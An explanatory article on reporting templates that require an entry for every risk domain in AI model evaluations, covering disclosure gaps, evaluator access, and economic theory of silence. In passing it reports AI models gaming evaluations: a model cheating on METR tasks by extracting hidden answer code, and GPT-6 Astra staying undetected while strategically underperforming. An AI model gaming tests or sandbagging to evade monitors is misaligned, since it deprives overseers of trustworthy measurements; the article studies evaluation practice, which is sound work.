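# Reporting templates that require a statement on every risk domain in AI evaluations

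## What is a template that requires an entry for every risk domain?

A domain template is a form for reporting tests of AI models. It has a fixed list of risk domains, which are categories of possible harm such as biological weapons, cyberattack or loss of control, and it requires an entry under each one. The entry may give a result, state that nobody ran a test, or state that a result exists but the evaluator is not disclosing it. Most reports on AI models take a freer form, and their authors choose which tests to describe.

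In an invented example, an evaluator called Larkfield spends eight days testing a mid-sized model before its developer releases it, then publishes a four-page report. On cyberattack, Larkfield writes that the model solved 4 of 50 hacking exercises, all four at beginner level. On biology, it writes that volunteers who planned a laboratory procedure with the model's help did no better than volunteers who had only internet search. Larkfield concludes that it found no dangerous capabilities. The report doesn't mention loss of control, the domain covering AI systems that act against their operators' intentions and resist correction.

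A hurried reader will probably come away reassured about the model as a whole. A careful one may notice the gap, provided she already knows that evaluators test for loss of control, and then she has to guess at the reason. There are at least five candidates:

1. Larkfield ran no test. It may have lacked staff or time, or the developer may have refused the access that a test would need.
2. Larkfield ran a test that failed, in the sense that it produced no usable measurement.
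3. The test worked and the result was bad. Perhaps the model tampered with the software monitoring it, and somebody preferred not to publish that.
4. The result was hazardous to publish, because a detailed account of how the model got past its monitors could help others do the same. The usual term for this is an information hazard, a risk of harm from publishing true information.
5. Larkfield judged the domain irrelevant, perhaps because it thought the model too weak to escape anyone's control, and saw no need to mention it.

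A regulator could move on after learning that the domain was irrelevant, but might want to stop the release after learning of a bad result. A single blank could also have two causes. For example, a finding that a model can disable its own monitoring would embarrass the developer and might show other people how to do it.

Even experienced evaluators have tests that fail. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks, tried to estimate the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. The model cheated often, in one case by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Discarding the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of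 13 to 11,400 hours. METR published all of these figures and wrote that it considered none of them robust. If it had left the subject out, readers could not have known that anyone had tried to measure it.

Developers and outside evaluators also dispute access. In *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, Faisal (2026) reported a complaint from Apollo Research, an outside laboratory that tests whether models covertly work against their developers. Apollo's head of research said that OpenAI had reduced an agreed assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

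### Dangerous capability evaluations and the people who run them

Larkfield's tests are dangerous capability evaluations, which measure whether a model can do things that would help cause serious harm. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, describes how to run such evaluations in its guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The evaluator first defines precisely what it wants to measure. It then picks tasks that test that capability and tries to get the model's best performance on them, a step known as elicitation. Without good elicitation, the evaluator may badly underestimate the model, because a model can do much worse with a poor prompt than with a better one. Finally, the evaluator scores the outputs and, where possible, compares them with a baseline such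 as human performance.

Other kinds of test also cover these domains. Larkfield's biology experiment is a human uplift study, which compares people who have the AI system with people who have only ordinary tools. Propensity evaluations measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and red-team testing looks for weaknesses in its safeguards. Assessing loss of control requires at least two kinds of test, because the risk depends on both whether a model could evade oversight and whether it tends to try.

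Developers run many of these evaluations themselves, and outside organisations then check or add to that work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes this division of labour for the companies in that industry association. OpenAI has supported outside testing of early model versions since GPT-4. For GPT-5 it arranged external tests of long autonomous work, scheming and deception, the planning of laboratory procedures, and offensive cyber capabilities. Governments also test models, and UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, prioritises chemical and biological misuse, cyberattack, autonomous systems, and societal impacts, including the manipulation of people's beliefs. The two lists only partly overlap, and a reader who knew only OpenAI's would not think to ask about tests of manipulation.

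A third-party evaluator, an organisation outside the developer that tests a model, usually has only the access the developer grants. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators often get days rather than weeks, and that many can only send the model questions and read its answers. Two outside teams had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Access has since widened in places. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards from within the company. The developer still sets the limits in such arrangements. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted one safety researcher who objected that none of the assessors could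 read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for these arrangements and that it expected to deepen them.

### From model cards to model reports

Larkfield's document is a model report, which describes a particular model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. Developers call theirs "model cards" or "system cards". The older name, "model card", comes from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), written mostly by researchers at Google and presented at a conference in January 2019. The paper mainly addressed bias. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and her collaborators then showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Buyers could not learn this from the documentation. Mitchell and her colleagues therefore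 proposed a one- to two-page record to accompany each released model, with the model's performance broken down by group, and wrote sample cards for a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector.

The proposed card had nine sections, from basic details and intended use to ethical considerations and caveats. In one of them, developers were already expected to make a kind of negative statement by listing uses for which the model was unsuitable. But the sections were "not intended to be complete or exhaustive", and developers could tailor them to the model and the audience. This flexibility made sense for a voluntary proposal covering everything from smile detectors to medical software, but it also meant that developers could leave out a section without breaking any rule.

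Developers of large general-purpose models kept this freedom when they began reporting on biological weapons, cyberattack and autonomy. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI wrote that it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". Readers of those cards cannot tell which findings, if any, OpenAI left out. A silent omission is a domain or result that a developer leaves out without saying so.

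### Why an outside evaluator might keep quiet

Larkfield's independence does not remove the problem, because a third-party evaluator can test an unreleased model only if the developer grants access, and it will want access to the next model too. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, illustrates the pressure with an imaginary evaluator who fears he won't be invited back unless his evaluation is glowing. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for full editorial control and for no payment or reward that depends on findings. Those conditions are sensible but hard to enforce when a developer can simply not invite an evaluator back. For an evaluator worried about this, leaving out a domain is the easiest concession, because it doesn't require writing anything misleading,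 as softening a result would. Contracts can also give developers influence over what evaluators publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR told readers that the company would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR also reported that the review changed none of its conclusions, so the case is evidence that a developer can hold this power, but not that OpenAI abused it.

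### The template and its three entries

A domain template takes away the option of writing nothing. Under each domain on the list, the evaluator must choose one of three basic entries:

- a result, which gives what the evaluator measured and what it concludes from that;
- "Not tested", which means that the evaluator ran no evaluation in the domain;
- "Withheld", which means that a result exists and the evaluator is not disclosing it to this reader.

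In this form Larkfield's report might open as follows, assuming that it ran no test for loss of control.

| Risk domain | Entry | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Result | The model solved 4 of 50 exercises, all at beginner level |
| Biological weapons | Result | Volunteers with the model did no better than volunteers with an internet search |
| Loss of control | Not tested | The developer gave access for eight days, too short for the planned test |

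Larkfield has done no extra testing, and its reassuring findings haven't changed. But even a reader who doesn't know the field can now see that they cover only two of the three domains.

If Larkfield had run a test and the developer had barred publication, the last line would contain "Withheld". Real agreements can create this situation. Transluce is a nonprofit and one of the four organisations working inside OpenAI. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms on which it will examine the company's own alignment tests. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and the agreement prevents it from publishing results on such models.

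The three entries do not separate all five explanations of Larkfield's silence. "Not tested" covers both a domain that the evaluator never got to and one that it judged irrelevant. "Withheld" covers both hazardous results and merely embarrassing ones, which is a serious weakness if the form has no space for a reason. If its test had failed, Larkfield could not truthfully enter "Not tested" and would have to report, as its result, that it obtained no usable measurement. The entries do show whether a test took place and whether a result has been withheld.

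Parts of such a template already exist. The Future of Life Institute survey gave companies an explicit option to state that they had commissioned no external testing before release, and companies that chose the other option had to name the testers and the risk domains they covered. The International Network advises evaluators to specify the scope of what they measure and acknowledge anything they exclude. Transluce has promised to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Under the terms Apollo Research negotiated, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), its reports will include the questions it could not assess, and OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. These commitments come from particular organisations and cover particular projects.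 *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, comes with a three-page template, but only for that area.

Advocates of such templates usually cite a model from medicine, the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials (CONSORT), a checklist of what authors should include when they report a randomised clinical trial. Many medical journals have adopted it since its first version appeared in 1996, but it has a mixed record on selective reporting, which means choosing which results to publish according to what they show.

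### Visible, true and any good

Arguments about reporting forms easily run together three questions, and it helps to ask them separately of any line in Larkfield's table.

A template directly makes gaps in a report easier to see. If its list includes loss of control and the form is complete, a reader can see whether Larkfield offers a result for that domain without comparing the report against a dozen others. The template doesn't help readers notice domains missing from its list.

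A complete form can still contain a false entry. If Larkfield tested for loss of control, disliked the result and wrote "Not tested", discovering the false entry would take evidence from outside the form, such as test records or the word of somebody who was there.

Larkfield could report its cyber result honestly and still be badly wrong about the model if the test was poor. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators can miss dangerous capabilities, and they expect more of these false negatives when access is shallow or time is short. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the finished model, shortly before release, come too late for some of the worst loss-of-control risks, which may arise while the developer is already using the model internally. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*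 that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the existing benchmarks. If Larkfield came back next year with more time and ran one of those benchmarks, it could replace "Not tested" in its loss-of-control entry with an accurate, reassuring number that is little evidence of safety.

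## How often do AI safety reports leave a domain unmentioned?

Larkfield left out loss of control altogether, so readers have no information about that risk. Suppose it had also left out how many volunteers took part in its biology experiment. Readers would then have a result they couldn't judge. A domain template addresses the missing domain but does much less about the missing number, because Larkfield could truthfully enter "Result" under biology and still describe the experiment badly.

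Recent reports from OpenAI and Anthropic omit few domains entirely. Both companies report on biology, cyberattack, loss of control and automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI. They cover harmful manipulation, where a model changes people's beliefs or behaviour by illegitimate means, less consistently. Researchers who compared three 2025 reports criterion by criterion found that details were often missing. Many models from other companies have no published safety results in any domain.

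### Models released without safety results

SemiAnalysis, a California technology research firm, looked for published safety results on 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters story, SemiAnalysis could match published results to only 31 specific models. Only nine of those models had results available at or before launch. The firm found no safety disclosure for 813 models, about 95% of the total.

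The developers of the remaining 13 models presumably published something about safety, but no result that SemiAnalysis could tie to the particular model. They may, for example, have given only a general assurance that they test all their models.

The 3.6% figure probably understates how often an important Chinese model comes with results today. The nine companies averaged about 95 releases each, and if SemiAnalysis counted every size and variant separately, one report on the largest model in a family might reasonably have covered several others. The count also starts in 2021, when developers anywhere published few tests for dangerous capabilities. These caveats do less to explain why 22 of the 31 results appeared only after launch, too late for anyone deciding on release day whether to adopt the model.

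The count covers only published results, and the companies may have run tests privately. Outside organisations also test models. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, describes testing by CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry. In July 2025 the institute released evaluations of 15 models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. It rated one "controllable risk", three low risk and nine medium risk. But CAICT anonymises most of the results it reports, so a reader may know that it tested a company's models without learning how any of them performed. If the company knows a model's score, the accurate entry for that model would be "Withheld" rather than "Not tested".

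SemiAnalysis did not count American releases, so its figures can't show that Chinese companies disclose less than American ones. American developers have also released models without much documentation. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, collected 22 model and system cards and found that Grok 4.6 was the first xAI model to come with an extensive one. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online index from the same project, dates Grok 4.6 to August 2026.

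Sometimes a report covers a related model instead of the one a reader cares about. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro. It would be risky to assume that a result for one model also holds for a related one. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on the same day and described them in the same card. But OpenAI rated Astra "High" for AI self-improvement and put Sol below that level, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported.

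Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Findings about the underlying model's capabilities should apply to both products, but findings about safeguards may not, so a report that covers both needs to specify which one the evaluator tested.

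### Which domains current reports cover

The table below shows how recent reports from two developers and one third-party evaluator cover five risk domains. "Result" means the report assesses the domain, however well or poorly. The OpenAI column combines two consecutive system cards, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) from September and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) from November. The Anthropic column combines the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 with the card for their 5.2 successors, whose sections Mowshowitz (2026) goes through one by one in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The evaluator is SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, and its column describes its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

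| Risk domain | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 | Anthropic, Claude 5.1 and 5.2 | SecureBio, GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | Result | Result | Result, biological only |
| Cyberattack | Result | Result | Outside stated scope |
| Loss of control | Result, under "alignment" and "monitorability" | Result, under "alignment risk" | Outside stated scope |
| Harmful manipulation | Not a tracked category | Result, on influence campaigns | Outside stated scope |
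| Automated AI research | Result | Result | Outside stated scope |

OpenAI publishes some unflattering results. It rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyberattack, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI says this means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Publishing this rating doesn't show that OpenAI publishes every alarming result, but it is a reason not to assume that each gap in its cards is a hidden bad result.

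Developers' reports cover loss of control under other names. OpenAI divides the subject between a chapter on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and one on monitorability (whether people can tell when it doesn't), so someone who searched the contents pages for "loss of control" could easily conclude that the company had skipped the domain. The findings were more reassuring on whether GPT-6 Astra tends to misbehave than on whether it could do so undetected. In a simulation built from more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, it drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But when researchers instructed it to evade monitoring, OpenAI reported that it was "able to remain undetected when strategically underperforming in evaluations".

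OpenAI's treatment of manipulation is the hardest cell to code. The GPT-6.2 card's section on tracked capabilities covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not manipulation. "No mention" would still be inaccurate, because tests elsewhere in OpenAI's cards come close to the subject. The GPT-6 Astra card reports how the model scored on emotional reliance among users under 18, and says the model should not "encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age. Making a lonely teenager dependent on a chatbot is arguably manipulation. The same card reports tests of whether the model deceives users about its coding work. Neither test measures whether the model could shift the opinions of a large number of voters, which is what many people who worry about AI manipulation have in mind. OpenAI could fairly enter "Result" under a broad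 definition of manipulation, but would need a different entry under a narrow one.

Anthropic's 5.2 card has a section on malicious influence campaigns in its chapter on agentic safety. "Result" seems the right code for manipulation, since such campaigns are a central case of it. But a person using a model to run a propaganda campaign poses a different problem from a model manipulating the person it is talking to, and a result on one is little evidence about the other.

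SecureBio's column is mostly empty because SecureBio specializes in biological risk. Its report describes an assessment of "capabilities relevant to biological misuse and the effectiveness of its safeguards", and readers shouldn't expect such a team to test for cyberattack as well. But stating the scope is less informative than listing what falls outside it, because a reader new to the field can't infer the omitted domains. On a domain template, SecureBio would write "Not tested" four times, which would take about a minute.

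SecureBio was forthcoming about its own domain, and disclosed a problem that OpenAI had already fixed and that readers might otherwise never have heard of. It received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, delivered preliminary findings four days later and sent OpenAI a final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. It tested several variants of the model with different safeguards switched off. An early variant, running without the separate filters that screen for biological misuse, rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout.

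In its published principles, SecureBio also promises to state in its public report when it considers its access insufficient and whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. Developers may not redact results to conceal unfavourable findings. These promises cover gaps within the assessments SecureBio chooses to make, and don't require it to list the domains it didn't assess.

Showing that a card omits a domain takes far more work than showing that it covers one. A heading is usually enough to show that a card contains a cyber result, but confirming that it contains nothing on manipulation requires reading the whole document and deciding how to treat borderline passages, such as the one on emotional reliance. The GPT-6 Astra card runs to about 28,000 words by Free Systems' count, and the 22 cards that Campsie and colleagues collected total roughly 476,000. They also found that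 some cards consist mainly of capability benchmarks, while others give much more space to safety tests or release decisions, so a reader who knows one company's card can't assume that the next company's will have the same parts.

### Details missing from a domain that a report covers

The best evidence on missing details comes from a study of chemical and biological testing. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. The reports are OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method, and excludes human uplift studies and red-team testing.

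The sample of three included only reports with enough information to compare. Some other companies had published too little about their biological tests, or no report on their flagship model. The sample therefore shows roughly the best reporting in spring 2025, and average practice was presumably worse.

STREAM has 28 criteria. Some are alternatives, such as those for human-graded and software-graded tests, so at most 23 apply to any one benchmark. For most benchmarks, two of the three researchers independently judged each criterion, recording the supporting passages and a short rationale. A benchmark partially met a criterion if the report included all of a specified minimum, and fully met it if the report also included all or most of a longer list of details. All three researchers then met to settle disagreements, usually by consensus and in a few cases by majority vote. They sent their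 judgments to the companies' safety teams and invited objections before finishing the assessment.

This procedure was careful, but the scores still depend on judgment. Only one researcher made the initial assessment of the Gemini report, for lack of time, though all three reviewed it afterwards. All three had also helped to write STREAM, the standard they were grading companies against. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable observers using the same rubric could disagree with some of their scores, or question whether particular criteria belong in the standard.

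Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met, partially or fully, by at least one report for at least one benchmark, and eight of those were met fully. No single report came close to meeting 16. OpenAI's report met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to a test of laboratory protocols, but 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. The best-documented benchmark in Anthropic's report met 11 of 23, and the best in Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. Much of the shortfall looks easy to fix, since at least one competitor had already published something similar for most criteria. On a virology test, for instance, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its results but not the scores of human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' scores but not the intervals.

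No report met the remaining seven criteria. None printed an example question from a benchmark. None fully described its elicitation, so readers could not tell how much better prompting might have raised the scores. None stated concretely which results would have changed the company's conclusion about the model. Anthropic came closest to this by publishing a threshold for each benchmark, but it did not explain how results above several thresholds would combine into a higher risk rating.

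Companies may have had decent reasons for some of these omissions. An example question could reveal something dangerous, and published questions can end up in the training data of later models, which would spoil the test. Details of elicitation might help attackers or have commercial value. Reed and colleagues reply that a developer can black out the name of a pathogen, and that publishing one question does little damage to a large benchmark. Their argument is persuasive for the private set of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions" in Anthropic's report. The report gave no example, so readers could not tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan a series of steps, which have quite different implications for someone trying to build a weapon.

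The clearest example of how much a small detail can matter is the Virology Capabilities Test, a SecureBio benchmark in which the model troubleshoots laboratory protocols. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% in a format where the model picks one correct answer from several options. SecureBio recommends a considerably harder format, in which the model must identify every correct answer. When SecureBio later tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader who saw only OpenAI's report would naturally conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of work. The scores in the easier format had probably reached a ceiling, so they no longer showed the difference between the two models.

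OpenAI's report said which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the report came out, so OpenAI had not hidden anything here. But the report did not explain how the choice of format might affect the score. It did explain this for a different benchmark, where OpenAI had replaced multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones.

The Gemini report had a different problem. It showed steady improvement from earlier Gemini models to Gemini 2.5 Pro but gave no human scores, so readers could not tell whether the improvement had reached a worrying level. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications to the chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison favors the model, because the experts answered a harder format than Gemini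 did. Even allowing for that, the chart, which had looked like routine progress, now suggested that the model was at about expert level.

A template that only listed domains would not have fixed any of these problems, though a template could ask for more under each heading. All three companies could have entered "Result" on the chemical and biological line without changing their reports, and a reader of the o3 report would still have had no reason to doubt that o3 and o1 were equally good at virology.

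The study describes reports that are now more than a year and a half old, and its three authors had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. But the reports still differ in format. In September 2026, Campsie and colleagues found that companies reporting the same benchmark may use different versions, tools or settings.

Developers can also add important details after publication. On 9 September 2026, six days after it published the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI revised the alignment chapter to clarify which evaluations it had constructed after training the model, and how one of them related to the training. These details matter because a model may do well on tests that resemble its training and behave worse elsewhere. OpenAI also expanded its discussion of limitations, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

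## Why might a required entry tell readers more than silence does?

A domain template would add little if enough readers assumed the worst about any gap in a model report, because developers with decent results would then publish in every domain to escape suspicion. Economists made this argument in 1981 about sellers who know more than their customers, and within a few years they had found good reasons why it often fails. Those reasons make up most of the theoretical case for a template. The most serious objection, from the same literature, is that a company forced to reveal bad results may prefer not to look for them.

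### Why silence should give a seller away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist selling boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples and know that the seller has counted the apples inside. The seller may label the box or leave it blank, but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, they should conclude that a blank box is empty. When buyers reason this way, the seller does best to print the exact number.

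Economists call this process unraveling. Smith's Stanford lecture notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, show it happening in steps. Suppose students' grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and only students above 3.8 reveal theirs. Anyone judging a silent student should then expect an average of 2.9. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 now gain by revealing their averages, which lowers the expected average of the remaining silent students to 2.45. The students just above 2.45 reveal theirs next, and so on down to the bottom of the class.

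Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. A salesman can always get the buyer to judge the product at its true worth by revealing everything, so no salesman will accept a lower estimate. The buyer understands how salesmen behave, so her estimates are right on average. If she overrated some products, she would have to underrate others, and the salesmen selling those would reveal everything instead. She therefore overrates none of them, and salesmen gain nothing by concealing data.

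In Grossman's model, buyers assume the worst about anything a seller leaves out, so sellers disclose voluntarily. He found it remarkable that this works even for a monopolist who will never see the customer again. In the model, a law requiring disclosure therefore adds nothing to a law against lying. A regulator who accepted this for AI would punish false safety reports and let developers decide what to include.

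The conclusion depends on strong assumptions, some of which fit AI testing badly. One is that buyers can easily check a claim after the sale, as they can with apples. Grossman gives the counterexample of a doctor who has made real contributions to the study of ulcers. Explaining them to a patient might take four years of medical school, and the patient can't verify the shorter claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A developer with a good result on monitoring evasion has a similar difficulty with most of its customers.

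Revealing the information must also have no downside for whoever reveals it. Smith credits Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) with showing what happens when there is one. If revealing a grade average were as bad for a student as losing 0.3 grade points, students below 2.6 would stay silent, and sceptical observers would estimate their average at 2.3. An AI developer might give away a trade secret, or create an information hazard by describing an attack in detail. Some developers would then stay silent even if readers were very suspicious.

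Milgrom also varied his model so that the buyer can absorb only a few of the facts the salesman knows. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one she heard. Few customers will read a long system card to the end, so its summary matters. A fixed list of domains gives the developer less control over what a hurried reader sees.

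The most important assumption for templates is that buyers know which topics the seller has information about. In Grossman's model, buyers are sure that someone has counted the apples. Milgrom acknowledged that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested that future work might let the number of facts the seller holds vary in a way the buyer cannot check, but he did not pursue the idea.

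### When readers cannot tell whether a test took place

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, tried to explain why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. The unraveling argument implies that they should publish it. But suppose that managers sometimes have no forecast and can't credibly prove it. Investors then can't tell whether a silent manager has no forecast or a bad one. As Smith explains, firms whose managers have no forecast are on average ordinary firms, so investors pay a middling price for shares in silent firms, and managers with bad news can get that price by saying nothing.

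Smith's equations, which include later work by Jung and Kwon (1988), can be used to put numbers on the student example. Suppose that one student in ten has no grades because their university issues none, that these students cannot prove this, and that they are on average as good as the rest. Students with a grade average below about 2.5 then do best to stay silent. If half of all students have no grades, the cutoff rises to about 2.8. It never reaches the class average of 3.0, because a student who is better than average always gains by saying so.

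Smith suggests that this model suits drug companies, whose investors often don't know whether a trial has produced results yet. It seems to suit AI evaluation at least as well. A reader who finds nothing about loss of control in Larkfield's report can easily believe that Larkfield ran out of time. If Larkfield had instead left out a bad result, the reader would struggle to distinguish it from the many evaluators who really did run out of time.

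If Dye's model is right, reports should also have fewer gaps in domains where everybody expects developers to have run tests. That roughly matches the patchier coverage of manipulation in recent reports from OpenAI and Anthropic. This is weak evidence for the model, though, since the companies may just find manipulation harder to define.

Truthful entries in a required template show whether a result exists, which removes the uncertainty Dye identified as the problem. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* studies a closely related change, in which investors sometimes learn whether a firm has received information. The more likely they are to learn this, the worse the news has to be before the firm withholds it. A template could therefore lead evaluators to publish more, as well as help readers distinguish withheld results from ones that don't exist. Evaluators with mediocre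 results might publish them because "Withheld" would make readers suspect something worse.

### A worked example

Suppose developers release 100 models in a year and 20 of them are dangerous in some domain, such as cyberattack. Evaluators test 70 of the 100. For simplicity, assume their tests are always right and they test dangerous and safe models at the same rate. They find 14 dangerous models and 56 safe ones. Of the 30 untested models, 6 are dangerous.

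With no template, evaluators who leave out only the bad results will publish 56 reassuring reports and say nothing about the other 44 models (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44 of the total). Those 44 include all 20 dangerous models, so a model with no reported result has a 20/44, or about 45%, chance of being dangerous. The table compares this with what readers should conclude under other practices.

| What evaluators do | What the reader sees | Models | Dangerous models | Chance of danger |
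|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omit all bad results | Silence | 44 | 20 | 45% |
| Omit all bad results and a quarter of good ones | Silence | 58 | 20 | 34% |
| Use truthful entries, and withhold all bad results and a quarter of good ones | "Not tested" | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| The same | "Withheld" | 28 | 14 | 50% |
| Falsely enter every bad result as "Not tested" | "Not tested" | 44 | 20 | 45% |

If entries are truthful, a model marked "Not tested" has a 20% chance of being dangerous, the same as a model picked at random. Readers learn nothing about the model, but they no longer suspect the evaluator of hiding something. The meaning of "Withheld" depends on which results evaluators withhold. If they withheld only bad results, all 14 models marked "Withheld" would be dangerous, so the entry would reveal a bad result. If they also withhold a quarter of their good results, perhaps because the details are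 hazardous, the entry covers 14 safe models as well, and the chance of danger falls to 50%. Readers can't tell the two groups apart from the entry alone, so it matters whether the form asks for a reason.

How much the entries help depends on how much risk the reader will accept. A company that will accept a 30% chance of danger should reject all 58 silent models in the second row, because each has a 34% chance of being dangerous. With truthful entries, it could accept the 30 untested models, 24 of which are safe, and reject the 28 with withheld results. A company that will accept only a 10% chance would reject all 58 either way. Most people would want to be at least that cautious about models that could help someone build a biological weapon. For them, the entries would mainly help by showing whether to ask for a test or for a withheld result.

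If evaluators falsely enter every bad result as "Not tested", as in the last row of the table, a required entry tells readers no more than silence does, and the figure returns to 45%. Fewer false entries would do less damage. If evaluators lied about 2 of the 14 bad results, "Not tested" would cover 32 models, 8 of them dangerous, and would imply 25%. If they lied about 7, it would imply 35%.

How much a template helps therefore depends on the expected penalty for a false entry. Some people who would leave a domain out of a free-form report would refuse to lie on a template, but relying on this would be unwise when a release is at stake. In the simplest calculation, a developer gains by lying if the amount it saves exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of discovery. If a bad result would delay a release at a cost of $50 million, and the chance of discovery is 5%, the penalty has to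 exceed $1 billion to deter a developer that cares only about money. The penalty might come from a court or from lost customers. Better record-keeping could considerably reduce the penalty needed by making discovery more likely.

### Do people treat silence as bad news?

These calculations assume that readers reason carefully about what a report omits. A reader who sees nothing about cyberattack and arrives at 45% has worked out which results evaluators tend to omit and how often they run tests. A less suspicious reader might stay at 20%, or not think about the domain at all.

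Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, used a laboratory game to test whether people draw the sceptical inference. A sender held private information and chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act. The researchers also asked senders what they believed receivers would do, and receivers what they believed senders had withheld.

Whether a sender gains by staying silent in a game like this depends on what the receiver infers from silence. Suppose the information is a whole number from 1 to 5, and the sender earns more when the receiver guesses higher. If senders hide 1 and 2, and each number is equally common, receivers should guess 1.5 when they see silence. A sender with a 2 would then do better to show it, leaving only senders with a 1 silent. But if receivers respond to silence by guessing 2.5, a sender with a 2 earns more by hiding it.

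Unraveling was incomplete in the laboratory. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and these expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld, and some senders exploited this.

This result is more troubling than a failure of unraveling in Dye's model would be, because the senders here had the information, so silence couldn't mean that they had nothing to report. However, Jin and colleagues limit their finding of too little scepticism to settings without repeated feedback. People who keep learning what silence concealed may well become more suspicious. Readers of AI reports seldom get such feedback, since nobody normally tells them afterwards whether a missing domain had a bad result.

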